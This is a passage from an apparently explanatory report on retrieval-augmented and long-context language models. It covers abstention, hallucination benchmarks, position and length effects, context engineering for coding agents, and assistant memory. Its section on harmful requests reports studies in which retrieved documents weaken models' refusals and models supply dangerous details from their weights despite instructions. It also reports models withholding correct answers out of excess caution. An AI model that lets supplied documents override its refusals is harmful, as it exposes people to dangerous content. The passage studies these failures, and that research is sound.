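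The damage occurs when the model answers even though the documents are insufficient. The table gives percentages for the 115 hand-labeled cases.

| Model | Context | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | sufficient | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | insufficient | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | sufficient | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4o | insufficient | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
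| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | sufficient | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | insufficient | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |

Only 52 of the cases had insufficient context, so a single answer changes the percentages in those rows by about two points. Still, Gemini and Claude each gave wrong answers in more than a third of these cases.

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of a model answering when the retrieved documents don't contain the answer. In one, the model was asked which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades on. The documents didn't contain the answer, but some irrelevant passages mentioned New York, and the model answered "The New York Stock Exchange". In another, the documents described a company's year without mentioning fundraising, and the model concluded that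 the company had raised no money.

Systems also make the opposite error, abstaining when the source document contains the answer. In one example, a model was asked what platform a travel company had introduced in April 2019. The software had split the document just after the sentence with the answer and gave the model only the text that followed, so the model replied that the platform was "not specified". The model was right to abstain given the text it received, but the system as a whole failed to answer the question.

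Making the model abstain whenever the rater finds the context insufficient would lose many correct answers. On the three larger question sets, the leading models were right in roughly 35% to 62% of the cases with insufficient context. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. Others came from the model's weights, either alone or combined with a fact from the documents. For example, one question asked which role an actress in a certain film had played in a television series. The context listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so that information had to come from the model's weights.

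### How often current models guess

Joren and colleagues' models date from 2024, and their percentages say little about today's assistants. For current models, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives a regularly updated measure of guessing without documents. The test asks factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, and its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

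The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions the model either got wrong or declined. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10/40, or 25%.

In the October 2026 version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Neither answered the highest share of questions correctly. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on that measure and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

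Published scores imply that Claude Fable 5.1 got about 9 more questions right in every 100 than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong. The test's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable answered 68% correctly and had a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% wrongly and held back on about 10%. Carbon had a net score of 54 and gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right, which implies about 59% correct, 5% wrong and 37% partial or unanswered. Fable's results might suit a user who checks every answer, but Carbon's are probably better for one who doesn't.

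These rates can change quickly between model versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the Gemini and Fable results because they predate the October version of the benchmark, which dropped questions that had become too easy.

A low rate on this test doesn't guarantee that a model will be cautious when it is given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro never answered FreshQA questions without documents, but it gave wrong answers to 40.4% of the hand-labeled questions whose documents were insufficient.

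### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared the effects of absent and wrong evidence on three small open-weight models, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. He tested them on the same questions under four conditions, with five passages in each context.

- **Supportive:** every passage came from the source of the correct answer.
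- **Degraded:** three passages did, and the other two were related texts without the answer.
- **Missing:** all five were related texts without the answer.
- **Misleading:** one passage had a false name, date or number in place of the correct answer, and the other four contained no answer.

A model should answer in the first two conditions and abstain in the last two. Setiawan sampled 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and from HotpotQA, where many answers require combining two facts. His software could produce a clean false passage for 532 of them. The model had to reply by filling in a form whose first field was either "answer" or "abstain".

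With an added instruction to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information, no model answered more than 1% of the questions with missing evidence on either question set. When the context included the misleading passage, the models still answered 41.6% of questions on average, ranging from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted falsehood and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason first about whether the context was sufficient lowered the average only to 37.8%.

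The failure occurs because the altered passage is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. Checking for sufficiency therefore gives no grounds for abstaining. The Verify prompt in FutureBench had the same problem with larger models.

The near-perfect abstention on missing evidence is harder to reconcile with the earlier results, since Joren and colleagues' much larger models often answered when they shouldn't have. The form probably helped by presenting the choice to the model every time. Models did worse with other materials in RefusalBench, a 2026 test by Muhamed and colleagues that Setiawan cites, where accuracy at declining stayed below 50% on questions that drew on several documents.

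Even the successful instruction made the models withhold some correct answers. In the supportive condition, they answered 79.3% of the questions with the instruction and 91.7% without it. Among 378 answers that turned into abstentions, 45.8% had been correct.

### Letting a second signal decide

Selective generation, including Joren and colleagues' version, leaves the answering model unchanged and uses a second signal to decide whether the user should see its answer.

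1. The model answers the question and estimates how likely its answer is to be correct.
2. A separate rater labels the context sufficient (1) or insufficient (0).
3. A small statistical model, fitted on questions with known answers, combines the two numbers into one score.
4. If the score falls below a threshold, the system abstains.

The combination is a logistic regression, which has the form

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁ × confidence + w₂ × sufficiency))

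where fitting sets b, w₁ and w₂. An insufficient context lowers the score without forcing an abstention, so a model that is confident for good reason can still answer.

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. If a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, its selective accuracy is 60%. If the system then withholds 30 answers that fall below a threshold, 24 of them wrong and 6 right, coverage falls to 70% and selective accuracy rises to 54/70, or 77%. A medical service might set the threshold even higher, while a brainstorming tool might hardly use one.

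Adding the sufficiency label to the model's own confidence raised selective accuracy by 2% to 10% in the better cases. The gain for Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA was over 5% at about 70% coverage. There was no gain for Gemma 2 27B on Musique, where it answered only 18.4% of the questions correctly and the fitted weight on sufficiency was zero.

The method also takes extra computation. The rater used here has 24 billion parameters, and estimating confidence for open-weight models required sampling 20 answers per question and then running further queries to judge them.

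Joren and colleagues also tried to train a model to abstain. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 3 on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 where the context was insufficient. On Musique, its abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning on the correct answers alone had eliminated abstention entirely, so the 400 examples helped, but far too little to restore the original abstention rate.

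A second signal, such as the model's answer from memory, can also help detect misleading passages. Setiawan had each model answer again without documents and tried two checks. The first abstains when a confident answer from memory differs from the answer based on the documents. The second uses a separate language model to test whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory. The last column of the table gives the share of questions that a model answered correctly under the simple abstention instruction but abstained on under these checks.

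| Policy | Answered, misleading (%) | Answered, supportive (%) | Correct answers lost, supportive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2 | 91.7 | 0.2 |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6 | 79.3 | 0 (by definition) |
| Reason first, then decide | 37.8 | 78.5 | 5.3 |
| Compare with answer from memory | 13.3 | 33.4 | 49.8 |
| Test passages for contradiction | 14.0 | 54.7 | 31.0 |

The checks catch most of the misleading passages but also reject much good evidence. Without documents, the three models answered only 12.0% of the 532 questions correctly, so their answers from memory often contradicted correct passages. On HotpotQA, Phi declined to answer 95% of the questions when it had no documents, so the checks usually had nothing to compare. The checks also accept a wrong answer if the model's memory and the altered passage agree on it.

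People add retrieval mainly for questions a model cannot answer from its weights, and on those questions its memory is least useful as a check. Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools and suggests looking for agreement among passages or running a second, independent search.

### Harmful requests

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether retrieval from a reputable source changes how reliably models refuse, using 5,592 harmful questions and eleven models. Each model received each question twice, once without documents and once with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those paragraphs. They used Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognize unsafe text, to judge the replies.

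Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe replies when they had documents. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Allowing the models to use their own knowledge as well made almost no difference.

Wikipedia contains some dangerous material, so An and colleagues had two models label the retrieved paragraphs. They counted a set of five paragraphs as harmful if both labelers flagged at least one paragraph in it, which happened for 5.3% of the questions. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies for some of the tested models.

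| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |

Harmful documents raise the rate of unsafe replies most, but they are rare. For Llama 3 8B, the rate is 31.5% with harmful documents, which make up 5.3% of cases, and 7.9% with harmless ones, which make up the rest. Harmless documents therefore contribute 7.5 points of the overall rate of about 9.2%, so about four in five unsafe replies followed documents that labelers had judged harmless.

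An and colleagues read a sample of these replies and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use. In one case, it used an article on countering climate change denial to write a misleading speech in favor of denial. In other replies, it added dangerous details from its own weights, despite the instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training consists mostly of questions without documents, so a model asked to summarize sources no longer treats the request as one it should refuse. The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly.

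Gemma 7B's low rates of unsafe answers are misleading because they came partly from poor reading comprehension. When An and colleagues gave it harmless questions along with paragraphs that contained the answers, it declined 22.2% of them, often because it failed to find the relevant information.

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in refusals among models that could decide when to search. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5 3B refused 96% without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with one of the web-search systems. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell less, from 96% to 85% with Wikipedia and 89% with web search. Reminders to consider safety had mixed effects. With Wikipedia, they raised Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate from 86% to 97% but lowered GPT-4o mini's from 85% to 76%.

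Yu and colleagues conclude that the decline is largely independent of what the search finds, because more accurate or deeper searches didn't change it much. But their search systems also gave the model new instructions and the new task of writing queries and summarizing pages. Comparing these systems with a plain chatbot can't separate the effect of that task from the effect of the documents.

### Separating the answer, the topic and the length

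When a search engine adds documents about a dangerous subject to a prompt, it makes the prompt longer, adds related words and may supply the answer. An and colleagues' main comparison changed all three at once. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) introduces a test that changes them in steps.

They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia articles, and they ran 346 of them, covering subjects from fraud to weapons and self-harm. They handed the documents to the models directly. With a real search engine, a model could have looked safe because the search missed the dangerous page. Each question appeared under four conditions:

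- with no documents;
- with random documents on safe subjects, such as gardens or birds;
- with documents on the topic of the question that did not contain the answer;
- with documents that included the answer.

Adding random documents lengthens the input without adding relevant information, so a rise in harmful replies would suggest that length is the cause. Replacing them with on-topic documents tests the effect of the subject, and the last step adds the answer.

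The table shows how often each model's reply matched the reference answer, in percent. On these questions, a high score is bad.

| Model | No documents | Random | On topic | With the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 41.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 3.2 | 12.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9 | 2.3 | 17.3 | 82.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 74.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 0.9 | 18.8 | 90.7 |

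An accurate reply isn't necessarily harmful, since it may describe a historical event without helping anyone repeat it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore had three safety classifiers judge the replies and counted a reply as harmful if at least two flagged it. By that measure too, all five models did worst when the documents contained the answer, and they were safest overall with random documents.

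On-topic documents clearly raised the share of harmful replies only for Qwen. The share for Gemma, Llama and Ministral was about the same as without documents, or lower, and Phi's rose slightly from a very low level. On one question, Qwen refused without documents. With on-topic documents, it noted that they lacked the information but gave instructions anyway. With random documents, it noted the same thing and stopped. An and colleagues described this behavior, in which harmless text on a subject leads a model to reveal dangerous knowledge stored in its weights.

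The new results confirm that a model's refusals without documents don't predict its refusals with them. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents, but the least safe with documents that were on topic or contained the answer. The results clearly support the more surprising claim, that harmless documents cause harmful answers, for only one of the five models.

Differences between the studies may explain part of the gap. An and colleagues sorted documents by whether labelers judged them harmful, while *RAG-Safety-Bench* sorts them by whether they contain the answer. Labelers in the first study could have judged an ordinary encyclopedia article harmless even if it answered the question. The questions in *RAG-Safety-Bench* also ask for specific details from particular articles, which small models often don't know. A related document can't lead a model to reveal details it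 doesn't know, so a test with broader requests might find the effect in more models.

The evidence on prompt length is weaker than it looks, because random documents led many models to reply that the documents didn't cover the subject. Phi-4, for example, rejected one request as dangerous when it had no documents, but when given articles about gardening, it replied only that they didn't mention the topic. If long prompts do weaken refusals, such replies could hide the effect. The results still rule out a large, general rise in harmful answers from irrelevant text, at least at the lengths tested.

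Phi's second reply also shows why abstentions and refusals should be counted separately. Both replies were harmless, but in the second Phi declined because it lacked information, and adding the right document would remove that reason. Supplying the text would likewise remove that reason for a model that never learned a dangerous subject. Putting the answer in the context tests whether the model declines because of the request itself.

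The classifiers often disagreed about what counts as harmful, with chance-corrected agreement between pairs of 0.47 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement. The results come from a single run of five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because sending them these questions would violate the providers' terms of service. They asked researchers with internal access to run the test and publish the results.

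## How the length and arrangement of the context affect answers

The retrieval experiments gave models a handful of passages at a time, but current models can read far more. The context window, the most text a model can take in at once, is a million tokens for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the website Agentpedia. A developer could paste in the whole staff handbook and years of email instead of searching them. The context would then include the sentence with the answer, but the model might still not use it.

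### Lost in the middle, then and now

In the best-known experiment on this, reported in *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. They mixed that paragraph with others that a search system had ranked as closest to the question but that lacked the answer. They then moved the paragraph with the answer from the start of the prompt toward the end, changing nothing else. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 20 paragraphs, about 3,000 tokens.

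| Model | No documents | Right paragraph only | 1st of 20 | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 88.3 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| MPT-30B | 31.5 | 81.9 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 76.1 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was most accurate when the answer was near the start or end of the context and less accurate when it was in the middle. When the answer was in the tenth document, the model did worse than with no documents at all. Even among models of that time, the effect varied. Claude-1.3's accuracy differed by only 4.2 points across positions, but it fell 16 points when the context included 19 other paragraphs.

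Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the design with newer models, using 20 documents and 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap between a model's best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Most models' curves were still U-shaped. But two points on 500 questions is about ten answers, and chance alone would usually produce some gap between the best and worst of five positions. DeepSeek's models had flatter curves when they reasoned at length before answering.

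This test was easier in one respect, because the other documents were random rather than close matches. That probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since Liu and colleagues also tried random documents and still found a U-shaped curve.

Position therefore has only a weak effect on large models working in English with prompts of this size. The effect can be much larger in other settings, such as multiple-choice questions in Chinese, where GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points depending on which letter marked the correct option, compared with 3.6 points in English.

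There is less evidence on longer prompts, and it doesn't suggest a U-shaped pattern. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with text near the end, and often did better with the middle than the start. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) had models find one planted sentence and reports no notable differences in performance across the 11 positions tested. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts work badly, but this finding doesn't serve that interest.

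### One fact or many

The leading models have nearly solved the problem of finding a single fact in a long text. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) gave several of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, inputs of 512,000 tokens, and the models scored near the maximum on standard recall tests. The same models differed widely, and often did badly, when they had to work out an answer from the whole input. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports the same pattern at 128,000 tokens and above, where several models do well on the basic tasks but the scores of all models fall sharply as the tasks get harder.

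In GraphWalks, another common test, the model gets a list of connections between points and must name the points that a given number of steps will reach. Scores run from 0 to 100, with penalties for both missing and wrong points. Agentpedia, quoting Anthropic's system card, gives Mythos 5 a score of 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1 over the same range. Not all of the decline is due to length, because, as Chroma points out, a longer list also gives the model a larger problem to solve.

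Experiments that vary one thing at a time suggest four separate causes of problems in long contexts.

### Facts that don't resemble the question

Chroma tested 18 models on planted sentences that varied in how easily they could be connected with a question. For each of two subjects, its researchers wrote one question and eight sentences that answer it. They used the kind of vectors that search systems use to score how similar each sentence was to the question. On one subject, the scores ran from 0.445 to 0.775, where 1 means the two vectors point the same way. The researchers then hid each sentence in essays or scientific papers at eight input lengths.

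In short inputs, the better models found even the sentences least similar to the question. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for these sentences than for the more similar ones. The question and the sentence stayed the same throughout, so the link between them can't have become harder to understand.

In one example from an earlier test, NoLiMa, the model must identify which character has been to Helsinki, and the only clue in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To connect the two, the model has to supply from its weights the fact that the museum is in Helsinki.

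This result supports retrieval less strongly than it may seem to. Chroma measured similarity with the same tool that ranks passages in a vector search, so sentences that a model overlooks in a long context would also tend to rank low in the search.

### Near misses and filler

Chroma's next experiment added distractors, sentences that almost answered the question, to the input. The question was about the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the correct answer was to write every week. One distractor gave a professor's advice instead, and another gave the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger with longer inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models most often gave a confident wrong one.

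In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) measured how much removing irrelevant text helps newer models. One of the tests, BABILong, scatters simple sentences about people, places and objects through prose from books, and the model has to answer questions such as where an object is. Arjmandi cut each of 240 prompts to a quarter of its length in two ways. One cut removed the middle, whatever it contained. The other removed only book text, so every relevant sentence remained. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a range where two runs on the full prompt differed.

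| Model | Full prompt | Middle removed | Only filler removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6 | 5.8 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5–33.3 | 15.8 | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7–72.5 | 28.3 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1–93.3 | 30.8 | 95.0 |

Removing the filler, which was book text unrelated to the questions, raised the scores of the two weaker models by 8 and 10 points and made no significant difference to the two stronger ones. The gain could come from less distraction or from a shorter prompt, since removing the filler changed both.

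GraphWalks comes closer to testing near misses, because its irrelevant connections look just like the relevant ones. Removing them changed no model's score significantly, although 50 prompts are too few to rule out a modest effect. In a third test, the user in a long conversation makes the same request several times, and the model has to reproduce one particular reply. Sonnet's score fell by 11.2 points when Arjmandi removed other turns, even though everything the task required was still there. Removing irrelevant text is usually harmless or helpful, but it can evidently lower scores too.

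### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They took short problems and put the evidence at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with filler between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did so for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower than with the short prompt.

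To make the filler less distracting, the researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces, but Llama's and Mistral's scores still fell on every task. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, which were 30,000 tokens apart. Llama's score fell from 86.1% to 66.5% on school math problems and from 57.3% to 7.3% on coding problems.

The masking result fits an explanation based on training better than one based on limited attention. Both Du and colleagues and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* point out that models see fewer long texts in training and so have less practice at connecting tokens that are far apart. *Effective context engineering for AI agents* also describes models as having an "attention budget". A model relates every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, and ten times the text makes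 a hundred times the pairs. But performance fell even with the filler masked, when no other text competed for attention, so a budget can't account for the fall.

Larger models' scores fell less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added up variables perfectly with 30,000 blank spaces in the prompt. The largest drop for a commercial model, 67.6 points for Claude on general knowledge, may be unreliable because the same table lists identical figures for Claude on two unrelated tasks, which looks like a copying error.

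Du and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant evidence, then answers from a new, short prompt that contains only what it recited. On math problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral 7B's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. With no filler, it still raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2%, so part of the benefit comes from reciting rather than from shortening the prompt.

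These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Arjmandi's figures suggest that length alone no longer hurts the stronger models of 2026 much on simple tasks, at least up to 32,000 tokens, the longest BABILong prompts he tested. Cutting three quarters of the prompt did not help Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 there, though it should have if length were still hurting them.

### Information that goes out of date

During a long task, the context fills with outdated statements. For example, a coding agent's history may contain six versions of the same file.

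One of the *LEAPS* tests is a version of the fairground cups-and-balls game. There are 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls. The prompt lists a series of swaps, each between two cups, then asks where the balls are on one of the tables. Longer prompts contain more swaps, and each swap makes an earlier position obsolete. At 512,000 tokens, leading models often did no better than random guessing. On two related tasks, one with piles of coins and one with orders in a market, they often did no better than a simple rule such as assuming that nothing had changed. Across all the *LEAPS* tasks, some models' scores fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. A model that misses one update can get everything after it wrong, whereas a recall question depends on a single passage.

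Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve these tasks with code and limited how much they could write while reasoning. One Qwen model copied out the swaps one by one and reached the limit around swap 817. An agent that can run a program would solve the cup game easily, and a coding agent can reopen a file instead of reconstructing it from past edits. The test is a better guide to how models handle conversations and records that nobody has organized for such tools.

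More reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. Raising the reasoning limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens didn't improve results further, and some open-weight models trained to reason at length did worse than the versions without that training. Reasoning seems to help more when documents contradict each other. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better when it reasoned at length. For 38.4% of them, they attributed the difference to conflicting documents that the model had failed to compare when answering quickly.

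### Choosing what a long task keeps in view

Anthropic uses the term "context engineering" for deciding what to include in the model's context at each step of a task. The aim is to find the smallest set of useful tokens that makes the desired result likely. This matters most for agents, which Anthropic defines as models that use tools in a loop, because every tool result adds text to the context.

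Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to move its website to a new payment provider, a job that takes several hours. Anthropic's advice is roughly to divide the information as follows, though some can be lost at each step.

1. **Loaded at the start.** The agent begins with its system prompt, descriptions of its tools and a file of project instructions, such as how to run the tests. Whatever the file's author left out or forgot to update is missing. The software may drop more. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that one of them, Hermes, uses only the first instruction file it finds in a fixed order of names. It also blocks an entire file if any part resembles an attempt to hijack the model.
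2. **Fetched when needed.** The agent keeps file names and links rather than contents. It searches the website's code for "refund", opens two files and reads the first lines of a long log. This is slower than loading everything beforehand, and the agent may never open a file whose name gives no hint of what it contains.
3. **Summarized.** When the window is nearly full, the model summarizes the conversation and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also carries over the five files it used most recently. The summary should keep design decisions and unsolved bugs, but it can lose a detail that becomes important only later, such as how the old provider rounded partial refunds. A milder method deletes only old tool results.
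4. **Kept in notes.** The agent writes its progress to a file outside the context and rereads it after each restart. Anthropic describes Claude playing Pokémon for thousands of steps with the help of such notes. They hold only what the agent thought worth writing down, and a mistake in them can survive every restart.
5. **Given to a separate agent.** A second agent reads the new provider's documentation in a fresh context. It may go through tens of thousands of tokens, but it typically reports back in 1,000 to 2,000. The main agent never sees the rest, including any warning that the second agent wrongly considered irrelevant.

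This advice comes from practice, and the post gives no figures for how much each technique helps. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) tests one of them directly by comparing Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model trained for the study to manage its own context, with GPT-5.4, which received each document whole. On questions that require adding up information from many items, the small model did worse on short documents and caught up once they exceeded 40,000 tokens. Dividing the work has a drawback, since mistakes in classifying single items and in merging the partial results also accumulated as documents grew.

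### Do instruction files help?

Many software projects now include a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that tells coding agents how the project works. Model developers recommend these files, so they are a good test of whether added context improves results.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran several coding agents on two sets of programming tasks and found that AGENTS.md files did not significantly improve performance, even though records of the agents' work show that they followed the instructions, tested more and explored the code more thoroughly.

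How the agent receives the file might matter too. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared three conditions with two agents, after removing the original file from each project. In one condition the agent always had the full text, and in another it received a hint about where to look things up. For most projects, the lookup material was an automatically generated wiki that was broader than the file, so that comparison changes the content as well as the delivery. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of such evidence, classes the results of both studies as null or conflicting and advises teams to measure the effect of their own files. Khatri also cites a study in which the files saved time and tokens, which a count of solved tasks would not measure.

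One plausible reason for the weak results is that an agent can learn much of what these files contain by reading the code. If so, the most useful lines would be those the agent could not find in the code, such as a rule against changing the refund code without asking its owner. Following such a rule may not raise an agent's score on a test that counts solved programming tasks.

### Long windows or selective retrieval

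The main argument for a long window is that a search can leave out the answer. When Arjmandi removed the middle of each BABILong prompt, the relevant sentences survived in fewer than 1% of them, and GPT-5.5's score fell from 92% to 31%. Real search systems are far more accurate than that, but less accurate than Arjmandi's careful selection, which used the test's small, fixed vocabulary to identify the relevant sentences. The smaller Claude models' gains of 8 and 10 points from this selection are therefore closer to a best case than to what an ordinary search would achieve. The stronger models did not gain significantly even when the selection was near-perfect.

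Some questions also need the whole text. If the shop's owner asks which complaint came up most often last year, every message is relevant and none can be removed.

The simplest argument for retrieval is that it saves computation, since the computation for relating tokens to one another grows with the square of the input's length. Adding documents may also help little. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that giving GPT-3.5-Turbo 50 retrieved documents instead of 20 raised its accuracy by only about 1.5%. Building a model for long inputs can make it worse at other things. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared long- and short-window versions of two families of open-weight models, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, and the long-window versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. It is unknown whether the leading commercial models are similarly affected.

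Whether to retrieve generously or select strictly depends on the model and the question. With a strong model and a question that a few passages can answer, missing the right passage is probably a bigger danger than including some irrelevant ones, so it makes sense to retrieve generously. A small model benefits more from strict selection. Neither approach is reliable for finding a running total or the latest of many updates. For those, it is safer to have a program calculate the answer, or to keep one current record and give the model that.

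## Assistants that remember their users

An assistant with a memory keeps such a record about its user. Suppose a woman who works at the kettle shop mentions to a chatbot that her doctor has raised the dose of her blood pressure medicine. If the chatbot has a memory, its software saves the fact as text and can add it to the context of later conversations. Otherwise, the fact is gone when she opens a new chat.

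The saved text can make later answers more useful. Researchers have also tested whether it makes a model agree with users too readily, disclose their details to the wrong people, or become better at persuading them.

### From a remark to a stored fact

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the assistant wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and the notes went out of date. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that compiles what seems useful from past chats. The 2026 version builds on that process and revises entries over time, so an entry about a trip planned for July is later changed to record that the user took it.

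Claude saves separate topics while the user chats and can search old conversations, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. Each project has its own memory, which other chats don't draw on.

Google's Gemini can use a user's email, photos and search history as well as the chat, if the user connects them. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, notes that a person's emails and photos often exceed the model's million-token context window many times over, so the software retrieves selected pieces for each request. If a user asks for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip, it looks up the booking and past restaurant reservations.

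Users can inspect and delete what these assistants remember, but deletion often takes more than one step. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete the source. In Gemini, users have to delete the chats that mention a fact and disconnect the app it came from. Google explains that the assistant could otherwise find the fact again in whichever remains. ChatGPT's summary of what it remembers may also omit details, so users can't be sure they have seen everything that could enter the context.

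### What memory improves

OpenAI illustrates the benefit of memory with an underwater photographer who asks what to buy for automatic flash control. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to check which parts fit together. With memory, it uses what it has stored about the user's camera, housing and flash units to recommend a particular trigger, and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both kinds of flash the user owns.

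Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to the user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. These figures compare two versions of the memory and don't show how much better off users are than with no memory at all.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that models can use a stored fact when they need it. It gave 18 models short lists of memories and 100 questions that depended on them. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to make full use of the relevant memories on only 2% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro on 4%, but Llama 4 Maverick failed on 59%.

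Determining when a fact is irrelevant is harder. Venkatachary describes a fault that Google calls "tunnel vision", in which Gemini plans a coffee lover's whole trip to Australia around coffee shops. Gemini may also treat concert tickets the user bought for a brother as evidence of the user's own taste, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left.

### Does a profile make a model more agreeable?

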